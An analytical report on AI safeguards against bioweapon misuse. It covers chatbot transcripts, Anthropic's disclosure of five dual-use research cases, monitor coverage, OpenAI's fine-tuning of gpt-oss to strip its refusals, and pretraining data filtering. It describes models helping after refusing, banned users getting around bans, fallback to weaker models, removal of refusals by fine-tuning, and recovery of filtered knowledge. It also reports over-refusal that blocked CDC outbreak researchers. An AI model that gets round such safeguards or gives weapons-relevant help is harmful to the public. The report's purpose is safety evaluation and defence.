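Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, ChatGPT said it would not help model how biological material spreads through the air, then helped model the spread of a harmless material. A grader who looked only for a refusal would have recorded this as a success. Another scientist, who remained anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He thought the 8,000-word response contained errors but could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

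Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said that text can sound plausible without giving a person what they need to act. OpenAI said that its example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations with an older Gemini model to be harmless and based on public information. It added that its newest models no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. This change suggests that Google saw some reason to withhold the answer, though it may have been purely a precaution.

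The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models supports the companies' reply about novices, since those with AI models completed the core tasks about as rarely as those without. But the companies could still be wrong about more capable users, whom the outside experts who read the transcripts for the Times often had in mind. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced attackers may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it, and that logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about what experienced people could do with AI.

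The transcripts are stronger evidence than the GPT-5 campaign in one respect: apart from Relman's, most came from publicly available products, and the text reached the scientists, so no monitor stopped it. But a failure rate can't be calculated from them, because Esvelt has tested chatbots for years and naturally shared the conversations that worried him, and the number of attempts that produced nothing worrying is unknown.

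The Times also reported that police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information that was already online. The published account doesn't cover what he already knew, so it's unclear whether the answers saved him any time.

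### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform. The company can see what its users asked and what its classifiers did, which journalists usually cannot.

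| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | Later edited research documents |
| Bird flu | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Did not block | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
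| Venom toxins | Largely did not block | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Other toxins and a viral protein | Largely did not block | Helped with computational redesign and progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with these requests, but the combination of this research and a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate. It found an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. A monitor's flag can therefore be useful even when the text is blocked, because the company can use it to decide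 what to investigate.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days, a very short time compared with the length of a research project. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues ask developers to measure how long it takes someone to get around a ban. The platform had also begun sending other companies' models requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

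Anthropic is less specific about how it found the other four cases. It connected the orthopoxvirus account to a group of accounts it had already banned. In the two toxin cases, its formal reason for banning the users was that they got around its regional restrictions. Someone doing the same research from a country where Anthropic offers Claude would not have broken that rule.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says that its classifiers robustly block research of this kind on its stronger models, which left only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave mostly clerical help. That estimate is plausible given how the models perform in tests, but outsiders can't check it against the messages.

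Moving a user to a weaker model protects people only if that model lacks the dangerous knowledge. When the Times asked Claude about an agricultural threat that Esvelt had reported, Claude refused and suggested an older version, which then discussed the threat in detail. Sanderford said the arrangement was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. This reasoning gets weaker as the fallback models improve. Opus 5, which now answers when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block a biology task, drafted the orthopoxvirus application.

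The classifiers passed that application because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. They passed most of the toxin work because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic harm, and these users were professionals studying new compounds. None of the three cases counts as a miss when measuring recall, so a classifier could score perfectly on a labelled set built from Anthropic's rules and still let all three through.

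### What the users intended

Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists. All five projects were dual-use. The venom project, for instance, was explicitly aimed at medical uses, including new painkillers, but its catalogue also contained starting points for paralysing agents.

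Some behaviour looked suspicious. Users concealed their location, though people in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve have to do this to use Claude at all. One user asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, but a scientist may have commercial or bureaucratic reasons to be vague.

Anthropic argues that skilled attackers would make their work look legitimate, and that researchers may not even know what it is for. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The example is a good reason not to treat an innocent explanation as proof. But if honest scientists and a secret programme would both produce innocent-looking research, we can learn little from how the research looks. Evidence from outside the conversation,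 such as who funds the work and what else the institution does, would be more useful.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. It says most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential, so Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* overstates the finding when it describes these as efforts with potentially concerning activity. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to imminent biological threats.

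Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The three cases that its classifiers let through support this. But the company chose which cases to publish and already sells less restricted models to verified organisations, so it would help if an independent reviewer could examine all the cases in confidence.

### Estimating what went unnoticed

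All these accounts cover only cases that somebody noticed. If a company catches a share *d* of the users who seek weapons information, it misses (1 − *d*)/*d* others for every user it catches. If OpenAI caught 300, it would have missed about 33 at a catch rate of 90%, 300 at 50%, and 2,700 at 10%. The Journal's findings are compatible with any of these rates.

A rise in detections could mean that more people are asking for dangerous help or that the company has become better at finding them.

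The monitor's recall, meaning the share of dangerous answers it blocks, is also unknown, because nobody has published how many it stopped in real use. If 20 dangerous answers reached ChatGPT's users, its recall was 99% if it blocked 2,000 others, but 50% if it blocked only 20. Newspapers could have written much the same story in either case, since journalists hear about the answers that got through.

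A company could estimate its misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. If one in a million of these were dangerous, it would have to check about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding even one. If 2% of them concerned biology and included all the dangerous ones, checking 60,000 biology conversations would give the same chance. That is a lot for specialists to review, but a slower, more accurate monitor could check the conversations first and pass only the doubtful cases to them.

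Anthropic can review only the conversations it keeps. It found that the platform in the chikungunya case reached Claude partly through services that retained no data, and it now argues that some retention is necessary to identify misuse. Retention reduces privacy for other users, including companies with confidential research.

### The cost to legitimate research

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, during an outbreak of hantavirus, a virus that people usually catch from rodents. How much harm the blocks did depends on what the researchers needed and how quickly they could get it elsewhere. Disease investigators ask how a dangerous virus spreads and what makes it worse, and these questions are the hardest for a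 biology classifier to distinguish from an attacker's.

False alarms are almost unavoidable when dangerous users are so rare. Sanderford told the Times that Anthropic was "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". The Decoder reported that OpenAI's executives, by contrast, told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers.

The harm from blocking is also hard to measure. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about viruses, so the rate for virologists could be many times higher. A blocked scientist may switch to another tool, and a drug or vaccine that arrives a few months late because of many small delays will never appear in an incident report. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford who has used AI to design a virus that kills harmful bacteria, told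 the Times that he sees "tremendous upside" in the technology, but also said that the newest version of his model could invent unknown toxins.

Esvelt wants companies to withhold more biology from the public and share it only with approved users, which is close to Anthropic's conclusion. This would work for the CDC, whose staff are easy to verify, if they are approved before an outbreak begins. It would be harder on students, small laboratories and scientists in countries the companies don't serve. Approval based mainly on credentials could also admit the wrong people, since the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report worked in what the company called a credible institutional context.

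## Models without a monitor, and models trained without the knowledge

A monitor acts on text that a model has written or is writing. OpenAI reports that the generation monitor would have blocked three useful answers from GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore able to write them, and its safety training didn't stop it, so anyone running the same model without a monitor could have read them.

### Two readings of a blocked answer

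One reassuring reading is that the layered defence worked. OpenAI built a monitor because it never expected safety training to catch everything. The training also seems to have provided much of the protection, since experts spent about 380 hours on the model and got only three answers that OpenAI thought useful.

A more worrying reading is that only the output monitor stood between those answers and the user, so the protection lasts only where the monitor runs. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) make this argument about current safeguards in general. Filtering a model's output leaves the capability in its weights, and some prompts may still bring it out.

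Both readings can be right, because the first describes a product and the second describes the model's weights, which someone could copy. If the weights are copied, even the second, more worrying reading understates the risk. Whoever holds them can leave out the monitor and also train away the refusals, so they would face no safeguards.

The monitor's value to the public therefore depends on how much dangerous use it covers, as well as on how well it works. Suppose a share *c* of attempts to get dangerous answers goes through monitored products, and the safeguards there stop a share *r* of those attempts. If every other attempt succeeds, the share that succeeds overall is

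1 − *cr*.

If safeguards cover 95% of attempts and stop 99% of those, about 6% of all attempts succeed. Improving the safeguards to stop 99.9% of covered attempts only lowers this to 5.1%, whereas extending coverage to 99% instead lowers it to 2%. A better monitor may also reduce coverage by driving attackers to models without one.

### Where the monitor is absent or relaxed

OpenAI says its biology monitoring covers all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning model and its "mini" version. It makes no such claim for the faster model that handles many ordinary ChatGPT questions, or for the still smaller "nano" version sold through the API. This may be reasonable, because these models are weaker and OpenAI didn't treat them as High capability. But ChatGPT users don't always choose which model answers. An automatic router may choose for them, based partly on how complex the question looks.

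A running monitor can also act too late. A user recording the screen can keep any forbidden text that appears briefly in ChatGPT agent's progress display. OpenAI does not report how often such fragments appear or how much they contain.

Vetted customers get a deliberately less restrictive system. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was building a Life Science Research Special Access Program for work such as biodefence. It said it would consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use of the model. Approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions but no help with weaponization, as was later the case with GPT-Rosalind-6.

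OpenAI doesn't say whether the three blocked answers belonged to the weaponization category or to high-risk dual-use biology. If they were dual-use, an approved customer could have received similar text by design, and the claim that the monitor "would have blocked" them holds only for the public product.

OpenAI relies on vetting to keep the risk small, but vetting an organisation doesn't rule out a malicious employee or a stolen password, and these risks grow with the number of customers. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss per year would be about 87%. OpenAI would then depend on its remaining monitoring to detect that the person using the account had changed.

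Developers also keep the helpful-only copies they use for capability tests. OpenAI claims its security makes theft of such a copy less likely. It lists controls on who can reach the weights, limits on data leaving its network, monitoring, and teams that look for spies and disloyal staff. OpenAI has published test results for its output monitor but not for these measures.

The claim is also mainly about helpful-only copies, although a thief who stole the ordinary version could probably make it helpful-only. A model as large as GPT-5 needs expensive hardware to run, so a lone novice would gain little from stealing it. A government or a wealthy group could run it and also publish it for others.

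### What happens to the text that testers obtain

The testers who obtained the three answers have read them, and so, presumably, have the staff who decided that they were useful for weapons development. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers posted answers or only methods in their shared Slack channel, who else could read the channel, or whether anyone later deleted the messages. Because the testers worked through the API, the text also reached whatever software they were using, and OpenAI doesn't say what they were required to do with their copies.

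OpenAI deliberately keeps some dangerous material, including the expert-labelled jailbreaks it used to test the monitor and the prompts from the ChatGPT agent campaign that it reused for GPT-5. If it deleted everything its testers found, it couldn't check whether a new monitor catches old failures.

A collection of a model's most dangerous answers, sorted by experts, would also be useful to an attacker. It would be easier to steal than the model, because text takes up little space and needs no special hardware. OpenAI says its internal report on the safeguards contains details that could help attackers, and it publishes only a summary. OpenAI doesn't describe how it stores the answers themselves. It could reveal how many people have access, how long it keeps the text and whether outside testers must delete their copies, without making the material less secure.

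### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own open model

OpenAI had to plan for having no monitor at all when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run or change it on their own computers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out before the release how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

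The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one further. The researchers played this role themselves, further training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's training system.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its ability on general tests. They then trained it to do well at biology, giving it a web browser and specialist material.

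The released model scored zero on a test of long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training material for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser, which suggests that gpt-oss already had much of the relevant knowledge.

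The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same overall. Gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on those four tests than the existing open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

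OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to that decision.

This is a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses, because an attacker doesn't have to use the released version. But the training material was fairly small and incomplete, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try retraining the model on the biology text that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. Later attackers may also have better methods. A company can patch a hosted product within days when someone finds a new jailbreak, but OpenAI can't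 recall the weights people have already downloaded.

The researchers retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison with other open models was uneven. The other models would presumably have scored higher if retrained the same way. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little new risk, but it also means the models already available were more dangerous than their scores indicated.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in comparing each release with what is already available. If ten developers in turn release models that each score three points higher than the last, every release looks minor, but together the releases raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of danger. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

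### How long a monitor's protection lasts

An attacker blocked by OpenAI can switch to an open-weight model if it can give the same answer. The monitor therefore mainly blocks help that GPT-5 can give and the best unmonitored model can't, and the amount of such help shrinks as open models improve.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If the same lag applied to biology, open models comparable with GPT-5 would have appeared between February and August 2026. A perfect monitor on GPT-5 would then have given up to a year of protection, which could still be valuable if governments and companies used the time to improve other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders.

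A lag in general ability doesn't show that open models also lag in biology, though, and there is little published evidence on the newest ones. The comparisons with gpt-oss date from mid-2025. The Beam trial of November 2026 included Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it had no internet-only group, so it couldn't show how much Kimi K3 helps a novice. An uplift trial of an open model would be particularly informative because the result would apply to a version that attackers can use and nobody can withdraw.

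### Removing the knowledge before training

Refusals are easy to remove from an open model, so some researchers try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. They filter its pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which it gets most of its knowledge.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed text about hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data apparently had little effect, perhaps because the same facts appeared often enough that the model could learn them from half the copies.

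O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, removed material much more thoroughly. They made a list of terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged every document containing at least two of them. Their strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training collection. For the final stage of training, a milder version kept flagged documents that a second program, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

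The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats. It is easy to score well above chance on the standard version without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, and the unfiltered model scored only slightly above 50%. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the model had to assess each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

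The researchers then trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats, to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge. The same kind of training quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

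The attack was still small, using about 0.05% as many tokens as the model's original training and taking about 17 hours on two processors. Wallace and colleagues, by comparison, assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think good training text may be harder to obtain, since a harmless research collection and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering produces a collection of dangerous documents as a by-product, and the researchers decided not to publish theirs.

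They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often made the filtered models score higher on the threat questions. The researchers suspect the false documents helped the models guess by familiarising them with biology.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it could also use classifiers to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Models trained on the filtered data did worse on harmful questions without losing ability on harmless ones. Anthropic has since developed Selective Gradient Masking, which tries to direct dangerous knowledge during training into particular parameters that the developer can later set to zero. A company could then train one model and keep a complete version for approved users,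 whereas with filtering it would have to train a second model.

### The cost to ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models lost no ability outside biology. It is harder to tell what they lose within biology, because vaccine research and weapons work share so much knowledge. A filter based on a list of alarming terms will also catch papers about ordinary diseases.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this kind of side effect using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They tried to make models bad at medicine while keeping them good at biology, the closest subject. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, every 50 steps of ordinary training, they used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text less accurately.

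They compared this with three alternatives: removing whole documents and doing nothing more, removing individual medical tokens, and unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a model after training. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. "Loss" measures how little probability a model gives to correct answers, so the more it increased, the worse the model became.

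| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions | Increase in loss on biology questions | Further medical training needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

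Every method did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology. Filtering out documents alone did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine. Suppression during training, the new method, did about a seventh as much, so it was more selective as well as harder to undo. Unlearning did the most damage to medicine, but an attacker could reverse it almost as easily as filtering.

Undoing the new method took about 20 times as much further training as undoing the removal of documents. The ratio was only three or four in the two smallest models and about 13.5 in the next size up, so the advantage may grow further in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 books, and only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. An attacker with a suitable collection of text could train on that much very quickly.

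These figures look far worse than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted the damage as undone once a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model might do this largely by picking up the vocabulary and style of such papers, before learning many of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, their suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with documents removed. By the end, however, they had lost their advantage on this measure over the better kind of filtering, which removes individual tokens.

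It is also unclear whether results for medicine carry over to weapons. Medicine is a huge subject that appears throughout the training data, while the knowledge that matters for weapons is narrower. That narrower knowledge might be easier to remove, but an attacker might also need much less text to restore it.

Developers of biological sequence models already commonly filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3, an open protein model, left out many viral proteins. Other researchers found that training Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, but they couldn't show how much protection the filtering had given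 because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. The 2026 study trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, so it can directly compare the resources an attacker would need.

### Restricting the model for each request

Rauba and colleagues propose leaving the knowledge in the model but making less of it available to most users. A language model contains large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The researchers rewrite each matrix as a sum of simpler parts in a fixed order:

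*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ₘ*a*ₘ, with *m* = *g*.

The setting *g* determines how many parts the model uses. The model works normally at the highest setting, but at lower settings it can't perform some computations, however a request is phrased. A company could choose a low setting for an anonymous user and a high one for an approved virologist without training two models. Rauba and colleagues report suppressing chosen abilities of a model this way with limited damage to its other abilities.

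The proposal is more than a second filter because it limits the model before it writes anything. But a program still has to choose the setting for each request, and it might choose a high one if an attacker makes a dangerous request look harmless. The proposal also gives no protection once the weights are published or stolen, because whoever has them can choose the highest setting.

### Handing the knowledge back

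A model trained without certain information can still use it when it is included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave models the relevant summary with each question. Models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. But no safeguard they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text.

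They suggest that a model which has to search for dangerous information would offer limited uplift, because a person could run the same search. The Virology Capabilities Test gives some reason for doubt, since novices with AI models did far better on it than novices who could only search the internet. But those models had learned biology in training, and a filtered model might be worse at recognising which papers matter. A filtered model with a search tool would probably help novices more than internet search alone but less than an unfiltered model, and a trial could measure how much.

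This limit is relevant to GPT-5 because OpenAI gave the model a web browser and a place to run code in all three bioweapons campaigns. The company doesn't say whether the three useful answers came from what GPT-5 had learned in training or from pages it found during the conversation. If it found the information online, filtering its training data might not have prevented any of those answers.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies could use this weakness by training a model without the sensitive knowledge, putting that knowledge in a separate database, and letting the model consult it only for approved users. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database with them. The public version could still read the open web, so the company would still need a monitor to check what the model finds and writes.
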